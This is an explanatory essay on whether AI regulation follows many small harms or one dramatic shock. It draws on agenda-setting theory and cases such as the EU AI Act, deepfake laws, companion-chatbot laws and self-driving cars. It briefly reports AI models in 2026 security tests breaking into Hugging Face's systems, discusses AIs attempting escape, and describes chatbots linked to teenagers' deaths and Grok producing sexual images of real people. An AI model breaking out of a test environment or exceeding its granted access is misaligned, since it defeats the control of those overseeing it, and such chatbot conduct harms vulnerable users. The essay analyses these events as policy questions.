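# Does AI policy change through many small incidents or one dramatic event?

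## How political scientists explain when a problem becomes law

Governments have begun to pass binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and observers disagree about what causes them to do so. Some expect rules to result from a long record of small harms, such as wrongful arrests, crashes of self-driving cars and hiring software that discriminates against women. Others think legislatures will act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine. The answer matters to anyone trying to pass or stop a rule, because a campaigner who thinks small harms lead to rules will spend money on counting them, while one who thinks it takes a disaster will draft a bill and wait. The question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests.

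Political scientists have worked on the general form of this question since the 1980s, mostly without AI in mind.

### Problems, proposals and politics

Much of political scientists' work on this question starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States to learn why some issues reach the government's agenda and others never do. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his answer as three streams that run side by side. In the problem stream, many conditions compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government work on proposals, often well before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest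 groups and who holds office.

A new rule becomes possible when the three streams come together, a brief opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs join the streams. They are people or groups who have invested time and money in a proposal and present it as the answer to whatever problem has just caught attention. The proposal usually has to exist before the window opens. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes how specialists refine ideas over time according to whether they are technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people whose votes they need. Kingdon called this long preparation softening up, and it can make an idea that first sounded outlandish seem like common sense years later, even if the facts haven't changed.

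Officials come to see conditions as problems in several ways, two of which correspond roughly to the two sides of the AI argument. An indicator is a count or a trend, such as the unemployment rate or the number of road deaths. A focusing event is a sudden occurrence, typically a disaster, that draws attention away from everything else. Kingdon thought indicators often needed "a little push" from an event before anyone acted on them. Flying is statistically safer than driving, for example, but aviation produces more focusing events because a plane crash kills many people in one place at once. Kingdon also noticed that events close together in time reinforce each other. A second crash can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. In his transport interviews, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash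 of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year.

The framework has well-known weaknesses. Researchers who use it don't always define its terms the same way, so one may call something a focusing event while another treats it as a background condition. It also explains change better than it explains long periods without change. For those periods, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points to the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones on "policy monopolies", stable arrangements in which one group controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy in such a field can stay the same for decades, then change quickly once the group loses control.

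### What a focusing event does, and what it fails to do

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, found Kingdon's idea of a focusing event too loose to test. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and used a much tighter definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full. An event has to meet five conditions:

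- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or see in it the possibility of future harm.
- The harm, actual or potential, is or could be concentrated on a definable place or "community of interest".
- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

The third condition includes near misses, which matters for AI because its worst feared harms have not happened. The last condition excludes slow developments that specialists have watched for years. A pandemic, for instance, fits poorly because experts see it coming and case counts build up over weeks. Even so, DeLeo and colleagues find no sharp distinction between indicators and events. When case counts rise fast enough, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the outbreak gets onto the policy agenda much as a disaster would.

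Birkland calls all of these *potential* focusing events, since nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw. Drawing attention is also easier than changing the law. School shootings in the United States reliably fill the news and the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debate in Congress, but seldom lead to much new law. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and thin school budgets. Congress eventually enacted harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, which were within its constitutional reach. By contrast, after years of legislative deadlock over oil pollution, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

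In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft written two decades after his book, Birkland (2019) judged his earlier account too mechanical. He now argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create new politics by themselves or guarantee any change. His cases support this. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and the official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people credit with ending the growth of American nuclear power, came about five years after the industry's protected position in Washington had collapsed.

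These are single cases, though, and a scholar who picks famous disasters will find well-known consequences. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, published in *Nature Communications*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries. They measured policy using the scores, from 1 to 5, that governments gave themselves on 22 disaster-preparedness goals under a United Nations framework. They then compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with its natural disasters in 2007–2011. They measured the number of disasters, the number of people killed or affected, and the financial cost, each relative to the country's own long-run average. The analysis allowed for national income, starting scores and type of hazard.

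They found that countries with more or worse disasters did not improve their policies more than others. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, although most countries (63) reported better policy over the period. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their historical averages, including Japan's losses from the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain in the sample, but Japan's did not change.

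Neither the number of disasters nor their severity predicted reform, which is a problem for both sides of the AI argument but doesn't refute either. The scores are self-reported and measure progress on a checklist, so a government could pass an important statute in a neighbouring field without changing them. Four years is also a short time to look for an effect. And we can learn little from an average across 85 countries about rare catastrophes far outside a country's experience, which are the only kind the Chernobyl argument covers.

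### Two claims, four outcomes, three checks

The two rival explanations can be stated as testable claims. The accumulation claim is that lawmakers pass binding AI rules once recorded harms, each too small to change the law alone, become numerous enough to be treated as a pattern. If this is right, rules should appear where harms have been recorded, and after them. The shock claim is that no significant binding rule will pass until a single event does harm too great for anyone to dismiss. This claim is bolder, because one substantial rule passed without a catastrophe would disprove it. Its defenders could say instead that no *sufficient* rule will pass, which may well be true, but they would then need to define "sufficient" before the next law passes.

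On Kingdon's account, a rule can pass because a proposal was ready and the politics were favourable, with harm playing only a small part. So AI policy could change without either many small incidents or one dramatic event being the main cause.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four different outcomes as one. Attention means news coverage, hearings and speeches. A bill needs only a sponsor, and most bills never become law. Companies can make a voluntary pledge within weeks of a scare, but it binds nobody and sometimes reduces the pressure on legislators to act. A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty that someone can enforce. Only binding rules count for or against the two claims, because if hearings counted as change, events would nearly always seem to change policy.

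When a binding rule does follow an event, the order of the two proves little. Three questions help to sort cause from coincidence.

1. Did someone draft the proposal before the event? If so, the event may explain the timing of the rule but not its content. The Patriot Act is an example.
2. Did lawmakers cite the event as a reason? If nobody mentioned it, it probably did not matter much. The reverse inference is weaker, because people name events when it suits them. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testifying in Congress were more likely to mention particular spills, while oil companies preferred to discuss oil spills in general.
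3. Did places without such an event pass similar rules? If they did, something else was probably at work. Nohrstedt and colleagues' study is this check applied to 85 countries.

Schiff's study comes close to applying the second question to a whole government. He took 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government had published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its own website, about 2,300 pages in all, and coded every paragraph for events, indicators, problems and solutions. He classed events as "traditional" if they concerned economics, technical advances, military rivalry or expert opinion, and as "transformative" if they were protests, scandals or disasters. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Thirty-one mentioned traditional indicators, and 13 mentioned transformative ones. The press had reported biased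 facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, but the documents mentioned hardly any of them.

Federal officials were therefore responding to events in those years, but not to harmful ones. They discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents, but in general terms and with few cases. This is a discouraging start for the accumulation claim, because the small harms were public and the people writing national strategy left them out. The evidence calls for some caution, since Schiff did the coding alone, used a much looser definition of an event than Birkland's, and worked mostly with executive branch texts, which would not show a legislator's reasons. He also notes that the documents barely reflect the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, but this means little because the paper he cites for it dates from 2020, the last year of his sample.

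### A hard case: ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. The European Union was then writing its AI Act, and the finished law contains obligations for general-purpose AI models that the original proposal lacked. Many people have concluded that ChatGPT led to these additions, which would mean that a product launch changed a law, something disasters often fail to do.

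Whether ChatGPT's launch was a focusing event depends on the definition. Under Birkland's, it is a doubtful case. The launch was sudden, nothing quite like it had happened before, and the public learned of it at about the same time as most politicians. It did no obvious damage that day, though it suggested future harms, such as mass-produced phishing and invented court citations. It most clearly fails the condition that harm be concentrated, because the possible harm fell on no particular place or group. Kingdon's older, looser definition also included "a powerful symbol that catches on", such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. He thought such symbols reinforced something already under way but were not its main cause. That description suits ChatGPT rather well, though Birkland would drop symbols from the definition.

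The drafting history allows a fairly good test. In EU lawmaking, the European Commission proposes a text, the Council and the Parliament each adopt a position on it, and the three then negotiate. The Council represents the member states' governments, and its presidency rotates every six months.

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Regulates uses of AI, with no answer for systems that have many uses |
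| August 2021 | Public consultation | Outside groups point out the gap |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's text | Leaves general-purpose systems out, unless combined with a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French presidency's text | Brings in systems that may serve high-risk uses |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT's release | |
| December 6, 2022 | Council's agreed position | Places some obligations on providers |
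| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Adds a tiered regime for "foundation models", the large models beneath such products |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Sets duties for all providers and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" |

The answer to the first question is partly yes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, acted as one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. It addressed the subject in a consultation paper dated August 4, 2021, and again in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which argued for bringing general-purpose AI into the law. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the French text of May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, replaced the Slovenian exclusion with a set of obligations. The Council adopted its position only six days after the launch, too soon for the launch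 to have shaped it much. The position left the Commission to adapt the obligations later, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that this provision had appeared in earlier Czech presidency drafts. The tiered regime, however, first appears in Parliament's position of June 2023, after half a year of public excitement about chatbots.

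Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues that people had spotted the gap early and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk is not a neutral source, since he heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and worked on these provisions himself. He also makes progress towards the rule look a little steadier than it was. He presents the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but that text mostly exempted it, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows. In late 2021 the Council was moving away from the rule that eventually passed. The dates still support his main point, because the Council reversed course under the French presidency, before ChatGPT existed. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity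 surprised EU legislators, which is compatible with Uuk's account, because lobbyists and the officials drafting a text can know about a gap that most members of a parliament do not.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer approached the second question by studying the stories about AI in the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, Goldmann's research institute in Germany, reports that those stories stayed largely the same and that ChatGPT had little effect on them. Parliament went on describing AI as something that Europe could govern well through coordinated regulation. This is compatible with Uuk's account, because a Parliament that already believed in regulating AI could extend the law to a new class of product without changing its general view. The finding does count against the stronger claim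 that ChatGPT alarmed Parliament into a new way of thinking. Neither source counts how often members named ChatGPT as their reason for a particular amendment, so the two answer the second question only indirectly.

The third is harder still, because ChatGPT reached most of the world at once, leaving few places without the event to compare. Researchers can still compare how different places responded. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the United Kingdom changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, but a change of approach is not a binding rule. In Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found preliminary evidence in newspaper opinion pieces that academics were leading a debate increasingly focused on risk while politicians stayed relatively quiet. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How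 is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, call the launch a focusing event and argue that it strengthened the largest technology companies. The EU differed in that it already had a bill under consideration and a draft clause on general-purpose systems.

The Act would probably have addressed general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably had much more influence on the stricter tier for the most capable models. That tier is binding. It requires model evaluations, adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. No catastrophe preceded it, which seriously weakens the strict form of the shock claim. There is little support for the accumulation claim either, because a popular product and a prepared argument moved the text forward without a long record of injuries.

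## What repeated small harms have changed

The claim that many small incidents add up to policy change depends on someone counting them. A legislator can't treat a hundred wrongful arrests as a pattern if nobody has listed them together. Since 2018, several groups have built public lists of AI incidents, and the best known follows the example of commercial aviation.

### Counting AI failures the way aviation counts crashes

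Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database in late 2018. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the aviation practice he hoped to copy. Aviation investigators separate accidents, in which someone dies or the aircraft suffers substantial damage, from incidents, which only raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. Investigators work out the technical and human causes of both and publish them in a searchable archive, so that other airlines can fix the same fault. McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

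Aviation's system for reporting near misses is the favourite model of people who think AI policy changes through many small incidents, but it owes a good deal to a single crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the government opened the reporting system, which is confidential, is run by NASA rather than by the regulator, and offers leniency to people who report their own unintentional errors.

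The AI Incident Database relies mostly on press reports. Anyone can submit a link, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated list. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to one of these. The OECD's "incident" is roughly what a pilot would call an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of "incident" as of July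 2025.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The database's incident numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards at the start of December.

None of these figures is a rate, because AI use has no agreed unit comparable to passenger miles in aviation. The counts are also unreliable. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, compared with 11 in the category of chatbot-related harm, because Atherton, who edits the database, had searched for older Kosovan cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The OECD, for its part, classifies hazards broadly. Its hazards for December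 1, 2026 included a former OpenAI researcher's prediction of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD's data, found that the share was stable. Either way, much of the growth in incident totals may reflect more AI and more reporting about it.

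There is little evidence that lawmakers have used the counts. McGregor's founding paper lists the expected users as product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. The OECD does aim its monitor at policymakers, and journalists and international bodies have drawn on both lists. In Congress, however, the databases have mostly been used to argue for building another one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a campaign group's memo, cited the AI Incident Database and NASA's reporting system in support of a federal version. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a 2026 bill for a voluntary national database, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on tracking AI incidents in July 2026. Neither bill is binding. Congressional staff may consult the lists without mentioning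 them, but it is hard to find a legislator who gave a total as the reason for a law.

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why aviation's reporting system has been hard to transfer to AI. Pilots report mistakes because the system isn't meant to punish them, but a company that documents how its chatbot hurt someone creates evidence that could be used against it in court. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing information is less contentious, and he admits that companies and governments have not shared incident data as he hoped.

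### Three series of harms and the rules that followed

Even if incident totals have influenced few legislators, the harms themselves might have influenced more. Deepfakes, chatbot-linked deaths and self-driving cars each have several well-documented cases. The previous section's three checks apply to all of them: whether the proposal came before the event, whether lawmakers cited the event, and whether places without such an event also acted.

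| Event | What followed | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018: a self-driving Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | Arizona suspends Uber's testing; no new federal law | One company only |
| 2016–2021: a string of crashes involving driver-assistance software | June 2021: federal order to report crashes | Yes |
| October 2023: a Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco | October 2023: California suspends Cruise's permits | One company only |
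| October 2023: fake nude images of pupils at a Texas school | May 2025: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes |
| January 2024: fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire | February 2024: federal ruling on AI voices in calls | Yes |
| February 2024 and April 2025: deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine | October 2025: California's SB 243; twelve state laws by September 2026 | Yes, though nine start only in 2027 |
| January 2026: Grok produces sexualised images of real people | Investigations in the UK and EU; a Senate bill | Mostly existing law |

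### Deepfakes

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them.

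The ruling's speed is less surprising given that the Commission had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023 and was interpreting a statute more than thirty years old. When the Commission announced the ruling, its chair mentioned misled voters, families cheated by cloned voices, and celebrities whose voices callers had faked. The robocall probably explains why the ruling came that February. It had little influence on the ruling's content, which covers phone calls but not a fake video of the same candidate on social media.

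The TAKE IT DOWN Act took longer and involved Congress. In October 2023, a pupil at a high school in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make nude images of classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and spread them on Snapchat. Berry and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill in June 2024 and repeatedly spoke about her. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In February 2026, it was still the only enacted law on the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe.

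Here too, members of Congress had been introducing bills against "revenge porn" since 2016, and most states already had laws against it. Berry's case added a child whom both parties wanted to help and a senator willing to use her name. The act applies to the people who publish images and the platforms that host them, but not to the software that makes them.

That gap mattered in January 2026, when users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Governments that already had the powers they needed responded fastest. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act of 2023. Within weeks the British government also brought into force an offence of creating such images, which Parliament had passed in 2025. The European Commission began proceedings against X under the Digital Services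 Act of 2022. In the United States, the Senate passed a bill letting victims sue, as it had in 2024, when the House did not pass it. State prosecutors were still going to court at the end of the year, when the OECD's monitor recorded a suit by New Mexico against xAI.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after long exchanges with chatbots made by Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of confiding in another of its chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Peralta died first, but her death had no early effect on policy because her family didn't sue until September 2025, after Setzer's mother had sued in October 2024 and Raine's parents in August 2025.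 For legislators, the event was the lawsuit, which put the chat logs and a grieving parent before the public on a single day. That comes close to Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time.

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after the Setzer suit and before Raine died. The bill fits the pattern of a proposal that predates the event usually credited with passing it, though Setzer had already died and his mother campaigned for the bill. Padilla said the issue hit close to home after Raine's death, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. Parts of the remedy predated both cases. California had required some commercial and political bots to identify themselves since 2019.

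The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 was modest. Shortly before he signed it, Governing, a magazine about state government, reported that the bill would require chatbots to remind young users every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, avoid sexually explicit images for minors, and direct anyone who mentions suicide to crisis services. Padilla's original draft went considerably further, and the bill lost supporters as he narrowed it.

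Other states followed quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. Most did not become law, but *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found twelve states with such laws by September 1. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and require companies to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Ten add protections for minors. Connecticut's is the most unusual because it forbids offering a companion chatbot to a minor at all if certain harmful interactions are reasonably foreseeable.

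On the third check, Florida, where Setzer lived, was not among the twelve states, while Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska were. A state therefore didn't need to have had a death to be among them, and having had one didn't guarantee it. The cases were national news, so every state was in effect exposed to them, but similar wording also spread from one legislature to the next, with help from companies.

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that the technology industry had heavy input into many state bills, and that some of those already enacted exempt most of the popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* (March 2026) compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, an exemption that could cover Google's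 and Meta's. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the strictest let only the state attorney general enforce them. Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing.

Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that companies can't verify who is a minor without invading users' privacy. That is a fair objection to strict age rules, but not a reason to exempt a chatbot inside a larger service from the duty to respond to suicidal users. By September, five of the six states had a companion chatbot law, though Nebraska passed its law through a different bill.

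Two states soon went further. In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. New York's earlier law had no special protections for minors, but on October 28 the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy and claims to be a real person with feelings. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the attorney general can sue for damages or have a chatbot shut down.

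This second round is the best evidence in the three series that many small incidents can change policy. No disaster occurred between the two rounds, but the cases had multiplied. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms by September, and eight states sued OpenAI in October. The politics were also favourable, since Hochul was running for re-election and public warnings about AI in general had grown louder.

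### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars test the two claims differently, because a death with a named victim led to almost no law. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. In 2017, the U.S. House had passed a bill that would have let companies put many more self-driving cars on the road and limited what states could require of them. The Senate version stalled and expired at the end of 2018. Some senators had objected to it before the crash, so the crash was at most one reason it failed. If the crash affected federal law, it most likely did so by helping to stop this permissive bill.

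The main federal rule came three years later and looks more like a response to many incidents. By June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, had opened investigations into some 30 Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver-assistance software had played a part. That month it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving such software or fully automated driving. Companies must comply or face fines. The order brings car-safety reporting closer to aviation's than any list based on press reports can, but it doesn't collect miles driven, so the data still don't provide a crash rate. The agency loosened the order in 2025.

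In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the full video. The federal regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports under the 2021 order. Atherton's list includes a similar response in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, which suspended a robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians in December 2025. Officials can withdraw a permit immediately, which may also relieve the pressure to write a new law. NPR reported that, as of September 2026, no federal law governed AI systems or the companies developing them. Self-driving cars remained under general vehicle-safety law,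 agency orders and state permits.

### Many cases, or a few that people could name?

Legislation does not seem to have followed the number of recorded harms. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group in Atherton's three-month list, with 27 entries against 11 for chatbots, yet a dozen state legislatures chose to regulate companion chatbots. The comparison is rough, given Atherton's warning about the groupings, and fraud was already illegal. But it fits the rest of the record, in which lawmakers named Elliston Berry and Adam Raine and rarely cited statistics.

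A series of small focusing events describes most of these laws better than the accumulation of many incidents does. But the chatbot cases did reinforce each other, as the plane crashes Kingdon described did. Raine's death carried more weight because Setzer's mother had already spent months telling legislators about her son. This kind of accumulation needs perhaps three or four memorable cases, rather than thousands in a database. The clearest exception is the 2021 crash-reporting order, which an agency wrote using its existing powers and files it had compiled itself.

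A victim's name being well known was not enough to change policy. Herzberg's was, but her family settled with Uber within two weeks. Berry's mother, Setzer's mother and Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, acted as policy entrepreneurs, going to legislators repeatedly. Both parties listened because a child had died or been humiliated. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Republican Idaho and Nebraska alongside Democratic Oregon and Washington among the states that acted.

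The same features make the laws narrow. A bill written around one child tends to cover what happened to that child, so legislators regulated companion chatbots and sexual images but not the underlying models. Regulators can also write rules only within their existing authority, which limited one telecoms regulator to acting on calls. Opponents find it easier to trim a bill about children than to vote against it, and this is roughly how they treated SB 243. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills. Sources described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills.

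Small harms have therefore led to binding rules, contrary to the strict claim that only a shock can change policy. But this process needs an identifiable victim and a family or official willing to campaign. It works much less well for harms spread over many people, such as a hiring program that marks down thousands of applicants who never learn why, and it has no obvious way to address a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

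## Whether a single large shock would change more

Some people hope for a shock mainly because some dangers have not yet hurt anyone. In AI policy, they usually hope for a warning shot, an AI event short of catastrophe that shows what a catastrophe could look like while there is still time to act. For this to work, a recognisable event has to come in time, people have to read it correctly, and governments have to respond with binding rules that fit the danger. If each step had a 60 per cent chance, given the steps before it (a number chosen only for illustration), all three would have about a one in five chance of happening.

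### Will a clear warning come in time?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It draws on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the people sitting alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people look to each other to learn whether alarm is acceptable, and that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it at once and knows they won't look foolish if they leave. He expected no such signal before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. Even a technology's inventors can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur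 Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later.

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She doubted that real fire alarms work the way he described, since people often ignore them. She also argued that AI is not unusual in lacking one, since climate change has none either and many people came to take it seriously as ordinary evidence built up. She thought that looking for one decisive signal distracts people from the many weaker ones already available.

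Yudkowsky's essay was about signs that a technology is near, not accidents. He and Nate Soares discuss accidents in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their answer is "maybe". They argue that an AI capable of overpowering humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. They also expect the public to get used to smaller signs, so that it would not be news when AIs tried a little harder to escape.

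They were too pessimistic on that last point. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in made the news, and two members of Congress introduced a bill within days. People who expected visible warnings have therefore been right so far, though nobody can say whether this one came early enough.

### Will people read it correctly?

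Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing about how people would interpret a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they write, AI companies could reply that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. The disaster would then speed up the research that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. They also point to COVID-19. As of August 2025, the riskiest experiments on viruses continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the mere possibility that a laboratory accident started the pandemic, which scientists still dispute, might have been expected to end them.

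In 2025, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, criticised the reliance on warning shots. She argued that an event can't persuade people by itself, because they interpret it using ideas they already have. After the July breach, the law professor Kate Klonick argued that hype about it points regulators to the wrong fixes.

People could interpret the breach in several ways, each with a different remedy. If it was mainly a security failure, developers need to isolate test systems better. If it was a failure of control, they need a reliable way to stop a model, though an off switch only helps if someone notices the problem in time. If it showed that companies are building systems they don't understand, the remedy would be to limit development. Legislators who want to act quickly will tend to choose the interpretation that supports a bill they can easily explain.

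People can also misread an event as more dangerous than it was. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up. Officials contradicted each other, and people could use the film's story to make sense of the confusion.

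### Will governments answer with fitting rules?

Three nuclear accidents show how loosely the size of a shock is related to the rules that follow.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission criticised the plant's operators and the federal regulator, which then tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by the end of the year. No treaty followed. The radiation had not crossed a border, and the United States could correct the faults alone.

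Chernobyl exposed a problem that no country could solve alone. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours and the other on emergency assistance. They could act within five months because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and the Soviet Union was a member. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so much of the drafting was done before the explosion.

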